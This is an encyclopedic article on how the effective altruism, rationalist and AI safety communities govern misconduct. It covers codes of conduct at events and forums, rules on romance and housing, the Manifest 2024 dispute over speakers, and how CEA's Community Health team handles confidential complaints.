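# Community governance in effective altruism and AI safety: conduct rules, complaints and accountability

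## The movements and who has authority in them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It overlaps with two other networks, the rationalist community and the field of AI safety, and many people in them work, live and socialise with one another. None of the three has a membership list or a head. A person who wants to report harassment, an abusive manager or a misuse of money has to find an organisation with some authority over the people involved, and sometimes no such organisation exists. Over the past decade these communities have adopted codes of conduct (written rules on behaviour for an event, group, forum or workplace) and policies on conflicts of interest, and have appointed contact people to take complaints.

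### Three overlapping networks

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Much of the money still goes to global health. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) credits giving through the charity evaluator GiveWell with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Reducing risks from AI became another main cause, and many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

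The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong and several organisations in Berkeley, California. Its members share an interest in clear reasoning and in the future of AI. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, traces the community to Overcoming Bias, a blog from about 2006, and describes its growth into a set of powerful institutions. Rao, an outsider with many friends inside, calls the whole community "the EA formation", which suggests how hard it is to tell rationalists and effective altruists apart from outside.

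AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It draws heavily on both communities but only partly overlaps with each. A donor to a malaria charity may never have read LessWrong, and an engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour may want nothing to do with EA. Olvera adds that many EA members, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

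The best available measure of EA's size is how many people attend or use the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's main conferences and online forum and supports local groups. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10,000 people as actively involved through these programmes in 2025. That year, 2,943 people attended CEA's EA Global conferences. The count of 10,000 leaves out anyone who takes part only through friends, a workplace or a group house, where CEA has the least say.

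The movement grew until 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency platform FTX badly damaged it. By November 2026 its fortunes had improved, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, said "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York. He also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, since global health and development has for years received much more money. The report also describes bitter attacks from the Trump administration, whose adviser David Sacks says EA-linked organisations belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that lobbies for regulation. By contrast, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticises the movement for growing too close to the AI companies.

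### Who can do what

CEA is the closest thing to a central body. Its Community Health team receives and acts on reports of problems in the EA community. CEA had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by its chief executive and its chief of staff. In July 2025 it merged with EA Funds, a grantmaker, so the same organisation now runs the conferences, takes complaints and makes grants. At the time of the report, CEA was the last project still inside Effective Ventures (EV), the paired UK and US charities that had legally housed it and other EA projects. It planned to leave by the middle of 2026.

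Funding is more concentrated than organisation. In *Decision making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) supplied around 70% of the money for building the movement. Movement-building projects that needed a million dollars or more a year probably needed its support.

Several kinds of body can act on misconduct, each within its own limits.

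| Body | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Discipline, move or dismiss a member of staff | Its own staff, within employment law |
| Charity's board | Remove the chief executive, order an investigation, close a project | One charity |
| Event or group organiser | Refuse entry, ask someone to leave | Its own events |
| Online forum | Delete posts, ban an account | Its own site |
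| Funder | Refuse or end a grant, attach conditions | People who need its money |
| Community Health team | Bar someone from CEA events, advise, warn others | Other groups, other employers, private homes |
| Charity regulator | Inquire into a charity, act against its trustees | How the charity is run |
| Police and courts | Investigate crimes, decide legal claims | Conduct that breaks the law |

A charity's board consists of trustees, who are legally responsible for its money and conduct. When a complaint concerns someone senior, trustees may order an independent investigation by someone outside the organisation, usually a law firm that the organisation itself hires. The Charity Commission oversees the trustees of English and Welsh charities, and its most serious step is to open a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation of the charity. Employers can also ask departing employees to sign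 a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the organisation.

The Community Health team has less authority than its name suggests. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the team is not CEA's human resources department and does not run admissions to EA Global, though it often gives input on them. The team advises local groups, and tells organisers in CEA's *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture* that "We aren't here to tell you what to do." Some groups have their own arrangements. According to EA NYC's *Community Health*, the New York group pays a licensed social worker as its part-time coordinator and requires everyone at its events to follow its code of conduct.

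Nobody can expel a person from EA. MacAskill, then a trustee of EV's UK charity, pointed out that nobody owns a trademark on the name, that anyone may call themselves part of the movement, and that it has no chief executive. He wrote that when something goes wrong, often nobody was formally responsible for it, and nobody had the job of assigning that responsibility.

Something close to expulsion does occasionally happen. *Decentralized Exclusion* (Kaufman, 2023) compares cases from EA, the rationalist community and contra dancing, a folk-dance scene. Anyone can host an event in all three, so a ban at one dance did not protect people at hundreds of others. Where a whole community did shut someone out, Kaufman found two conditions: misbehaviour so clear that nearly everyone who looked into it would agree, and detailed public accusations that doubters could check. Many people learned of the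 case at once, and they could point newcomers to the evidence whenever the person reappeared. Kaufman, whose wife worked on the Community Health team, relied on a handful of cases he knew, so this is more a practitioner's rule of thumb than a finding. It also requires somebody to accuse in public, and people have good reasons to refuse, including retaliation, unwanted scrutiny and the threat of a defamation suit.

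### Why misconduct is hard to govern here

In EA's main hubs, people date, share houses and work together, and sometimes decide on each other's grants. Amber Dawn (2023), writing as an insider in *In mild defence of the social-professional overlap in EA*, largely approves of this but acknowledges several drawbacks. The overlap creates more conflicts of interest (personal or institutional ties that could bias someone's decision, or appear to), especially where many people have several partners. It excludes people who are in the profession but outside the social circle. It also makes it hard to consider leaving, because home, friends, partner and income all come from one community. Someone deciding whether to complain about a colleague has to weigh the same possible losses.

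Ties of this kind extend to senior leaders. eNCA notes that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who also works there. Such a marriage is unremarkable in a small field and implies no misconduct, but it means that ordinary rules about who may decide what apply far more often than they would among strangers.

Opportunities also come from a small number of people. MacAskill named 17 senior figures, including himself, all of whom had held a position at Open Philanthropy or a senior position at EV. In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women who said they had experienced misconduct in the community, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One had earlier written that men controlled most access to funding and opportunities. A member of the Community Health team replied that the TIME article gave an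 inaccurate picture of how the team and the community worked.

Much of what people report happens in places that no institution runs. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), in which a Vox writer who belongs to the community responds to the TIME article, distinguishes settings by the remedies they offer. An employee can go to human resources and then to a lawyer, and someone at a professional conference can go to the organisers. Neither remedy is available for drinks after work, or for a dinner like the one in New York where, one woman told TIME, a man harassed her. Anyone can host an "EA party" or start an "EA group house", because nobody certifies the label. Even when somebody wants to establish the truth, it is often unclear whose job that is. The writer had taken part in several volunteer-run processes elsewhere and concluded that most people lack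 the skills for it.

Trust makes all this worse, because people arrive expecting others to share their good intentions and may take "EA" on an invitation as evidence that the people there are trustworthy. Julia Wise, a community liaison on the Community Health team, asks readers of *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (2022) not to assume that anyone has screened the people they meet at EA groups or events.

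### An invented complaint

Suppose Dana, a researcher, goes to a party at a group house in London. Another guest, Martin, assesses applications for a grantmaking charity and has been assigned Dana's. He keeps making advances after she tells him to stop, then says he looks forward to reading her proposal.

The hosts can ask Martin to leave and never invite him back, but that only covers one house. The charity has far more leverage because it employs him, so it can question, discipline or dismiss him. It can also insist at once on his recusal, meaning his withdrawal from the decision on Dana's grant because of the conflict of interest. Without his remark about the proposal, the charity might have said that a private party was none of its business.

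If the managers do nothing, Dana can escalate the concern to the trustees, who can overrule the managers or bring in an outside investigator. Above the trustees is the Charity Commission, which would examine whether they had done their duty but would not rule on what Martin did at the party. The police could investigate if his behaviour amounted to a crime.

The Community Health team could listen to Dana and, with her permission, speak to Martin or alert the charity. It could also bar him from EA Global. It could not dismiss him, reassign her application or stop him from going to the next party. The moderators of the EA Forum would have little to act on, because nothing happened on the forum. Dana's employer could support her but has no authority over Martin.

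If Martin were instead a wealthy man giving away his own money, there would be no employer, trustees or regulator for Dana to complain to. She could still go to the hosts, the event organisers or, if he broke the law, the police. She could also speak publicly, if she was willing to.

### The case for formal rules, and the worries

The usual first reason for having rules is to protect people. Future Perfect adds that EA has a special responsibility for what happens to young people who build their careers around its priorities, because it urges them to do so.

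A second reason is to retain talent. *My experience with the Community Health team* describes how someone still on the edge of the community reported an incident, felt protected, and stayed, though the writer says leaving would have been easy. This is a single account by someone who now works at CEA, and people who left after a bad experience are less likely to write for the forum. But the need for talent can also count against acting. Wise lists as unresolved the team's trade-off between not hampering projects that are short of good people and avoiding a culture in which productive people can predictably get away with bad behaviour.

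Organisations have a stake in one another's conduct because they share a reputation. MacAskill observed that onlookers will treat EA as a single entity however it is structured, so one group's failure harms all of them. Employers and charities also have legal duties. Charities in England and Wales, for instance, have safeguarding duties, which means they must take steps to prevent harm to the people they deal with and respond when it occurs.

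Critics of formal rules worry about fairness to the accused. A reporter may refuse to let the accused know that anyone has complained, and Wise concedes that restrictions imposed in such cases are "unfair if the concerns are false or overblown". The objection is serious, but having no process is even less fair. Communities then rely on a whisper network, in which acquaintances privately warn each other about a person. The accused gets no hearing, and newcomers, who most need the warnings, hear them last.

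Others worry about protecting open discussion, which both EA and the rationalist community value. Wise's trade-offs include encouraging people to share research even if they have behaved badly in private, and not cracking down so hard that men feel one slip or one distorted accusation will ruin their lives. Complainants can be silenced too. When the woman TIME quoted on funding wrote on a forum that EA's culture was hostile to women, one commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

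MacAskill put the handling of bad actors first among the arguments for a more centralised movement, but he leaned towards less centralisation overall, partly because no central EA body could enforce its decisions as a government does. Future Perfect doubted that CEA had the resources to police everyone, and warned that a failed attempt could leave people believing a place was safe when it was not. CEA has grown since then, which partly answers the doubt about resources, but its merger with a grantmaker gives people who fear concentrated power more to object to.

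Amber Dawn raised the most general objection, arguing that adults should be free to choose their friends and partners, and that the harm done by an effective social norm is hard to see because it prevents relationships from starting. Commenters replied that many limits apply only to people in a particular role, which they are free to give up. For example, a company bars managers from dating the people they manage, and a charity bars its fundraisers from dating major donors. This answers most of the objection, because such workplace rules restrict private life only when it affects a decision about someone's job or money. Amber Dawn largely accepted the reply, and proposed that an employer should congratulate a couple in this position and find the junior one a new manager. Another commenter pointed out that in a team of five where the chief executive is dating a member of staff, the new manager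 would still answer to the chief executive.

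## Codes of conduct at events, local groups, forums and workplaces

The workplace rules that Amber Dawn accepted require an employer, but most codes in these communities come from people who run an event, a local group or a website. The texts are similar because organisers borrow from existing codes. AI Safety South Africa's *Code of Conduct*, dated March 2026, credits four EA groups and CEA as its models, and the 2024 AI Security Forum's *Code of Conduct* shares several sentences almost word for word with an older EA Global text.

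### Events and groups

Everyone who registers for an EA Global or EAGx conference agrees to CEA's code of conduct. The current text, published in *Minor updates to the EA Global Code of Conduct* (Darnell, Harling and the Community Health Team, 2026), forbids offensive, disruptive or discriminatory actions and communication, unwanted sexual attention, and harassment. In January 2026 CEA added bans on recording people without permission, misrepresenting one's credentials and excessively promoting one's own services. It added the recording rule partly in anticipation of AI devices that transcribe conversations. An older version asked attendees to explain to the other person what they found unwelcome, if they felt able. The 2026 text drops that request but still requires participants to stop immediately when another participant asks them to.

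CEA may warn people who break the code, remove them without a refund or refuse them entry to future events. It may do the same to people who repeatedly make other participants uncomfortable, even if they haven't broken a listed rule. The code offers no appeal. Attendees can report problems to contact people at the conference or to the Community Health team, whose procedure is described in the next section.

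EA DC's *Code of Conduct* governs the Washington group's events and online spaces. Members can report to either of the two directors, to the community health coordinator of the New York group, to CEA, or through an anonymous form. The New York option matters most when the complaint is about a director. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Anyone penalized has 14 days to appeal in writing to the group's board, which must decide within 30 days. Most of these codes provide less of an appeal process. But the group also reserves the right to remove members "at any time for any reason, with or without explanation", and members removed without explanation would find it hard to contest the decision.

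The Washington code also requires members to avoid activities that could damage the effectiveness or reputation of EA DC "or any other organization in the effective altruism community". Read literally, this covers a member who publicly accuses an EA employer of mistreating staff, and it makes no exception for honest complaints, although the drafters presumably had scandals in mind. AI Safety South Africa adopted a narrower version that protects only its own reputation.

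The *Code of Conduct* of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, and does not treat an unsubstantiated report as a false one. Reports go to a Designated Safeguarding Contact, who can order people to stay away from each other or change where they sleep while the facts are still unclear. The code describes these steps as precautions, not findings of fault. The process is weakest for complaints about the safeguarding contact or a senior leader. These should go to an outside adviser or board contact, but the code lists that person's name as "to be confirmed", even though it requires an independent route to be available at all times.

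AI Safety South Africa named an outside contact for complaints about its core team. Appeals went to the network's director, who was also one of the people receiving reports. The Cape Institute for Safe AI (CISAI)'s *Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, has since made CISAI responsible for complaints in the network's spaces as well as its own.

### Online forums

Forum rules regulate content much more closely than event codes do, because moderators can reread what people wrote. On the EA Forum, Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which other staff have since revised, rules out hate speech, harassment, needless rudeness, deliberate misinformation, clickbait titles and voting from several accounts. Since the latest revision, authors must also disclose at the top of a post if AI wrote more than 10% of it. Moderators can delete posts, suspend accounts or ban people, and a ban on a person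 covers any account they use. Under *Some moderation team principles*, moderators should consult the others before banning anyone.

Two of the Forum's rules affect accusations of misconduct. Users may not reveal the real name of someone who is anonymous on the Forum or elsewhere online. And in *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, the moderators announced that they would reply to anonymous accusations that lack evidence with a note urging readers to be sceptical. Anonymous accusers therefore keep their anonymity but lose some credibility. This seems fair on a site where anyone can open an account in minutes, although it is hardest on people whose evidence would identify them.

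Users can appeal through a form. Under the guide, someone outside the moderation team is supposed to review every appeal, but Lizka's successors still list that process as unfinished. Meanwhile, the moderators have improvised. In one case, three moderators who had not been involved in the decision to ban a user reconsidered the ban and replaced it with a limit on how often the user could post. In another, some moderators had ties to a user whose voting looked suspicious, so those who decided the case saw only anonymised information.

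LessWrong relies more on discretion. Its moderators check newcomers' first posts and comments before publication, and reject many for weak reasoning or for ignoring arguments that the site has already covered. In *What's with all the bans recently*, a discussion on the site, the argument for rate limits over bans is that a restricted user can still complain about the restriction and answer comments on their own posts. The moderators think they owe explanations to established users but mostly not to new ones, and they do not work from a fixed set of rules. One user objected that people who prize explicit reasoning ought to write their criteria down and apply them consistently. The objection has some force, but losing a place on a discussion site is much less serious than losing a job or a grant, and the moderators mostly judge the quality of argument. For the same reasons, their approach would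 be a poor model for handling a harassment complaint.

| Rules | Reports go to | Who decides | Heaviest sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | Contact people on site, CEA | CEA | No entry to future events | None in the code |
| EA DC | Directors, New York coordinator, CEA | Organisers | Permanent ban | To the board, within 14 days |
| PauseAI | Safeguarding contact | Safeguarding contact and other "essential decision-makers" | Permanent ban, referral to authorities | None in the code |
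| AI Safety South Africa (March 2026) | Internal contact, outside contact, director | Leadership | Permanent ban | To the director |
| AI Security Forum (2024) | One named person on site | Organisers | Removal from the event | None in the code |
| EA Forum | Moderators | Moderators | Ban | By form |
| LessWrong | Moderators | Moderators | Ban | Informal, by message |

### Romance, power and shared housing

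Much of an EA Global conference consists of one-to-one meetings that attendees book through an app, often with somebody who could hire or fund them. A person who accepts a meeting for career advice and finds it has become a date may not feel free to say no bluntly. The older code barred attendees from using the app to request romantic meetings. The current code bars them from using the app or scheduled meetings for romantic purposes, which also covers a meeting that began as a professional one. Attendees who meet elsewhere at the conference, such as in the lunch queue, may still arrange a date if both want to.

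EA DC goes further and forbids all romantic or sexual communication at its events and in its online spaces, even by direct message. Members also may not circulate dating documents there (profiles, sometimes several pages long, that people write to find a partner). *How EA DC can help you get the most out of visiting* explains that friendships are welcome, but official events exist for professional purposes. AI Safety South Africa chose a middle course. Members may approach someone outside official programming, but not through its WhatsApp or Slack channels. They should first consider any difference in power, and they must accept a refusal.

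The Washington rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out whether an advance was welcome. But it moves the advance to a bar or a house party, where the code doesn't apply and the organiser still has influence over the newcomer. *A workable romantic non-escalation policy for EA* proposed a rule tied to the organiser's role, under which organisers should not make romantic advances to newcomers. One commenter thought this suited one-off events better than long-running groups, where a newcomer eventually becomes an established member, and suggested applying it for the first few months. Another, who had helped run a university group in Australia without dating anyone who attended, did not see the difficulty. A time limit would answer most of the objection, though someone would have to decide when a person no longer counts as a newcomer.

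Employers can ask for more. At Apart Research, which does AI-safety research, a manager who begins a relationship with anyone in their reporting line must disclose it within 48 hours. All staff must disclose relationships that create a conflict of interest, or appear to, and the policy requires disclosure or recusal in hiring, internships and grantmaking. Later sections cover the conflict-of-interest policies of larger grantmakers and CEA's current staff policy on professional and personal interactions. Rules about disclosing relationships can miss advances. Martin, the grant assessor in the invented complaint, would have had nothing to disclose, because he and Dana had no relationship. The charity would need a separate rule against making advances to an applicant while a decision is pending.

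Staying in a colleague's home saves money but is harder still, because a guest who feels uncomfortable at midnight has to find another bed, and the host may be a future employer. The codes of EA Global, EA DC, PauseAI and AI Safety South Africa contain no rule about it. A programme that provides housing can at least move people. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS, which trains AI-safety researchers, used the whole of Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, as both office and housing. Excluding someone from a workplace like this can also leave them without housing for the rest of the programme, and a complainant may share a corridor with the person they have reported. PauseAI's power to change accommodation during an inquiry is useful in such cases.

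### Where coverage stops

EA Global's code extends to "related social events" but does not define them. It clearly covers an official reception, but it may not cover a dinner that six attendees arrange themselves or a party across town that half the conference attends. EA DC's code covers what the group runs or sponsors, and CISAI's covers officially branded events, programmes and public assets.

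EA UK's *Sexual Harassment Policy* promises to take allegations seriously regardless of when and where the harassment happened, and EA NYC's *Sexual Harassment Policy* makes the same promise in nearly the same words. A group with such a policy can act on what one member did to another in a private flat, though a small group will struggle to establish what happened at a party it did not host. Even so, this is the better rule for newcomers, who have no reason to know which gatherings are official.

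Venues fill only part of the gap in conduct rules. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, owns Lighthaven and rents it to "a wide variety of people/projects", as it announced in *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*. The host rules in *Aumann Hall at Lighthaven*, Tagvenue's public listing for one of the venue's rooms, cover smoking and outdoor noise after 10pm. Rules on how guests treat one another depend on whoever hires the space, so they can change from one event to the next.

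Conduct rules at group houses and private retreats depend entirely on the hosts. PauseAI requires its own large multi-day events to have an identified safeguarding contact and a quiet place to retreat to. No such obligation applies to friends who rent a cabin for a week of research, or to an organisation that never adopted a code.

### Manifest 2024: views or conduct?

In June 2024 The Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism, the use of scientific language to rank races. One of the events was Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future outcomes. The article contained factual errors. In *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* (2024), an EA Forum thread, one reader complained that everyone was discussing the errors and hardly anyone was discussing the allegations about the speakers.

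A pseudonymous attendee made the critics' case in more detail in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024). The writer had mostly enjoyed the festival and two related events, and found people friendly, but counted eight special guests associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited differences between races. The writer said these guests attracted others who came mainly for such topics and used euphemisms and slurs to test who was receptive. Many of them went to an afterparty at the home of Curtis Yarvin, a political writer whom the attendee called anti-democratic and who had not been at Manifest. The attendee wanted EA to keep more distance from the rationalist community and to press that community not to host such speakers.

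The organiser who had invited most of the guests responded in *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024). He said he had looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share and would appeal to attendees, and that he did not endorse all their views. He argued that prediction markets need people who disagree, and that meeting in person reminds opponents that the other side is human. A couple of months before the event, the organisers had worried about inviting too many controversial people, and he had tried to balance them with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". He said the event's safety measures included two community contacts, full-time guards and a list of people barred for past misconduct in the rationalist and EA communities.

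All those precautions concerned conduct. The organisers used their own judgement about whom to invite, and EA Global's code would not have changed that, because it governs what people do and communicate at an event, not what they have published elsewhere. But it would have covered slurs in the corridors. The two sides were closer on this point than they seemed, as another organiser wrote that using slurs and making others feel unwelcome was "not a thing we aspire to".

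Commenters tried to find a principle for deciding whom to invite. One argued that the problem was exclusionary beliefs, meaning those that threaten the standing of people in the room, and that a heated dispute over nuclear power excludes nobody. Another called the idea incoherent, because any belief will put somebody off, and saw demands to drop a speaker as a heckler's veto. Someone replied with a thought experiment in which Alice sincerely believes that people named Bob are evil aliens she should attack. The sceptic agreed that organisers could turn Alice away, but only because she was likely to commit a crime. Others then imagined an Alice who would behave politely while arguing that Bobs have no moral standing. The distinction between exclusionary beliefs and other contentious ones survives this exchange reasonably well, because a speaker who supports nuclear power has not denied that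 its opponents belong in the discussion, even if they dislike the speaker.

A code that banned speakers for their beliefs would be hard to apply to real people. A professional forecaster said he stayed away from Manifest because of guests such as the writer Richard Hanania. He first cited a Hanania essay whose title compared pronouns with genocide, then apologised when readers showed that he had misread it. He stood by his objection to a Hanania tweet that he and others took as calling black people animals. Hanania replied, through another commenter, that the words referred to criminals and people who make excuses for them, and that it was "an unthinking tweet in the moment". Readers disagreed about whether to accept this explanation. Under such a code, volunteers would have to settle disputes like this one before every event. Organisers do better to enforce rules on behaviour and to defend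 their invitations openly as their own choices.

The organiser also cited feedback forms, on which attendees gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend. But those forms could not reach people who had stayed away, such as the forecaster. One commenter observed that the contact people could miss problems too, since someone hurt by a speaker might hesitate to approach them when the organisers had invited that speaker.

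## How the Centre for Effective Altruism handles a complaint

Anyone can take a complaint directly to CEA's Community Health team, which has five staff. The team has few formal powers, so its influence comes mostly from what people confide in it and from the organisers and funders who ask for its opinion.

### From one contact person to a team

CEA dates the team's work to 2015. Julia Wise, a former social worker with experience in psychiatric care and domestic violence services, has handled cases there since 2016. In 2018 she advertised the role in an EA Forum post, which three of the team's liaisons have since expanded into a guide (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2018). Catherine Low taught physics and organised EA groups in New Zealand before joining the team in mid-2021. By August 2022 the team had five members.

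Complaints took up little of the team's time. A 2022 update from the Centre for Effective Altruism put casework at roughly 10% of capacity. Much of the rest went to "thin spots", meaning useful work that nobody else in EA was doing. For example, the team pressed organisations to seek favourable media coverage of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

In May 2023 the team renamed itself Community Health and Special Projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement, *Community Health & Special Projects*, said the team was considering leaving CEA, EV or both, and moving some of its effort into AI safety. One commenter objected that EA had just been through several catastrophes, yet the team most involved in managing risk was widening its scope instead of concentrating on the gravest dangers. Staff replied that nearly everything on their list was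 there because it might be a source of such dangers. Another commenter asked what the team could do about a harmful person in AI safety who didn't want to attend CEA's events. The team conceded that it would have fewer ways to act there, but thought the field might be important enough to justify the effort.

The team is still part of CEA, and in 2025 it went back to its original name. Its remit has also narrowed. In an older set of answers, CEA described work on how the community reasons, including talks and software tools, and said it had hired a specialist to take over communications. The current answers focus on interpersonal harm, risky projects and advice to groups. The team still has some link to AI safety through Jonathan Mannhart, now a liaison, who built the community health framework for ML4Good's AI safety training camps.

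The team's leadership has also changed, and with it the route for complaints about the team. Nicole Ross, a former trustee of EV's US charity, ran the team until at least early 2025. Wise now runs it and still takes cases. In September 2024, *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2024) directed complaints about the team to Ross, and complaints about Ross to the head of CEA or to EV. Complaints about the team now go to Wise, and complaints about Wise can go to her manager, Oscar Howie, or to Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA. All three work for CEA. CEA now has its own board, with three members according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team*, but the published route does not include it.

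### Making a report

The Centre for Effective Altruism intends most reports to come through a web form, which people can fill in anonymously. Those who would rather talk can arrange a live text chat from an anonymous email address or a call with the video off, as the Centre's *Contact our community liaisons* explains. People making a report can choose a caseworker by speciality. The Centre lists Low for city and national groups, Darnell for university groups and problems relating to gender, and Wise for serious interpersonal harm and mental health. People can also ask the team not to share a report with one of its members, for instance because that member is a friend of the accused.

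The team asks people to report minor problems too. In one fictionalised example from Wise and colleagues, Aisha reports that a man on an EA programme made comments that struck her as sexist, though probably thoughtless. She wants nothing done unless somebody else complains. Nobody does, so the team takes no action, but it would have remembered her report if a second one had arrived.

The reporter and caseworker then agree on who may know what. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy*, in force since August 2024, a reporter can ask a caseworker to keep identifying details even from the rest of the team, or can let staff share information with whoever needs it in order to act. A middle option might be to give the accused only a summary of the type of concern. The team may ask a reporter to allow more sharing, but it promises to accept a refusal.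 It admits to a few mistakes since 2015, some because nobody had discussed how much confidentiality the person expected.

The policy allows staff to break a confidence if someone is in serious danger, which they had done once by August 2024. They may also have to inform colleagues or lawyers when the accused or the victim works for CEA's parent charity, when the misconduct took place in one of its spaces, or when a court or regulator demands information. The policy also makes an exception for potential crimes and other serious misconduct by anyone "associated with effective altruism", which, read literally, covers most of the serious complaints the team is likely to hear. In practice, staff give the lawyers an outline, and the lawyers very rarely ask who is involved. By the team's account, the parent charity had only once shared private information from its files for legal reasons, and everyone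 concerned had consented.

Dana, the researcher in the invented complaint, would therefore want to know who employs Martin before she said much. If he assesses applications for EA Funds, he works for the same organisation as the team, and her report could lead to disciplinary action even if she doesn't want it to. Under the policy, she can email the team's assistant a list of names, with Martin's hidden among others, and learn which of them are employees. The assistant does not pass the names on. She can also ask a caseworker, without identifying anyone, whether a certain kind of behaviour would have to be reported to HR or the lawyers. The arrangement is elaborate and a distressed person may never discover it, but it lets Dana decide what to disclose while she still controls the information.

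### From report to decision

Before starting, caseworkers check for conflicts of interest. A caseworker who is a close friend, housemate, or current or former partner of the accused, or who has personally received funding from them, tries to hand the case to a colleague. If the accused is a senior manager at CEA, a trustee or someone who controls a major grant to the team, every caseworker has the same conflict, so staff must talk to CEA's leaders, its lawyers or both about alternatives, such as paying an outsider for a second opinion. The rule does not guarantee that second opinion, and the leaders may be close colleagues of the accused. Complaints among CEA's own staff normally go to its HR department, and the team was not involved in the internal harassment case described in a later section.

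If the reporter agrees, the caseworker approaches the accused. Wise said in 2022 that she told the person what she had heard and asked whether they wanted to add anything. The two sides typically agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about how to interpret them. Some then talked, directly or through Wise, and some apologised. In other cases she remained unsure what had happened.

If the reporter refuses, the caseworker has to decide without hearing the other side. Wise illustrates this with "Steve", a composite of several real people. A former partner found his behaviour during an argument intimidating. People where he used to live said he had a reputation in several EA groups for being pushy, and one said he had pressured them to let him stay in their house when they wanted him to leave. None of them would let Wise identify them to him. When Steve applied to EA Global, she told him he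 could not come to CEA's events because of several concerns, and that she could not say what they were.

In such decisions, Wise weighs the harm to the accused if the report is wrong against the harm to others if it is right. She does not describe a fixed standard of proof. She usually settles on private restrictions. She keeps the person out of CEA's conferences, advises against giving them certain roles, and sometimes tells a local organiser what type of concern she has heard. She would usually object to an accused person organising a group but not to them doing research, which involves less contact with newcomers.

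### What the team does, and how often

The fullest public record is a set of anonymised summaries that Wise published in August 2022. It covers every case of interpersonal harm that the team handled over twelve months, roughly 2021. Wise gave the total as 19, but the list has 20 entries.

| Response | Example from Wise's list |
|---|---|
| No action | After speaking to both people, Wise judged a public accusation of abuse to be unfounded |
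| Advice | An attendee at an online conference learned how to avoid another attendee |
| Feedback to the person | Someone who had made another member uncomfortable years earlier discussed it and sent an apology |
| Informing others | Wise told the host of an event that a person involved seemed to be misrepresenting their accomplishments |
| Exclusion from CEA events | Wise barred a person whom others had reported for threats and for deliberately endangering someone |
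| Public warning | None on the list; Wise describes these as very rare |

In that period the team barred two people from CEA's conferences, one of them for at least the next conference, with no decision yet on later ones. Wise and other moderators also removed a third person from an EA Facebook group. In four cases the team took no action or declined to help. Most of the other cases ended with advice, a conversation or a plan for what to do if the person returned. Wise considered the year typical. CEA does not appear to have published a comparable list since, or a total of the people it has barred, so these figures are a poor guide to the team's present workload.

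Since then, the team has changed how it describes warning others. In 2022 Wise listed informing other groups and organisations among the team's ordinary responses. The 2024 version of the guide referred to "you or us" informing others, such as a local organiser. The current version mentions only the reporter doing so, and the current FAQ no longer lists it as part of the team's work. The team now seems to leave more of the warning to reporters, who may be the least willing to do it. It still offers to pass information to an organisation on behalf of someone who wants to stay anonymous.

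In December 2024, the person mentioned earlier who reported an incident and later joined CEA's events staff described more fully what the system can do. The writer was 21 and attending their first EA conference, in London in 2021. By this account, a man active in the community began touching the writer inappropriately at an afterparty and persisted after hearing that it was unwelcome. The writer was embarrassed and afraid of seeming to make a fuss, and at first refused to report it, so a partner emailed Wise. Wise replied quickly, explained her thinking and took steps to make the man less likely to hurt anyone else. Many months later, the writer learned that two more women had reported him for something similar. The account does not name the man or give his side.

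The incident happened at a private party, where no organiser had authority over the guests. CEA could still act because the man presumably wanted something from it, such as a place at the next conference. A central team also had a chance of noticing that three people were describing the same man, since three separate hosts would probably never have discussed the complaints with each other.

### The price of confidentiality

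Confidentiality makes people more willing to report, but it can leave the accused without the details they need to respond. If Steve doesn't know what he is accused of, he can't point out that a witness has confused him with someone else, or produce messages that change how an argument looks. Wise accepts that this matters, because hearing from the accused has sometimes greatly changed her understanding of a case. Steve may also tell his friends, perhaps sincerely, that CEA banned him for no reason he knows of. The team can't correct him without exposing the people it promised to protect, so his friends hear only his version.

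It can also prevent the team from helping. In one of the 2021 cases, a member reported that another had sexually assaulted them years before. The two were already in a restorative justice programme, in which the person who caused harm and the person harmed work out together how to repair it. The survivor did not want the other person publicly identified or removed from the community. Wise met the other person, discussed how their views and behaviour had changed, and told them that she would warn others if there were any further violation. She did not have permission to do more. In another case, a group member who reported unwanted touching did not want the person responsible to know about the report, which left the organiser with few options.

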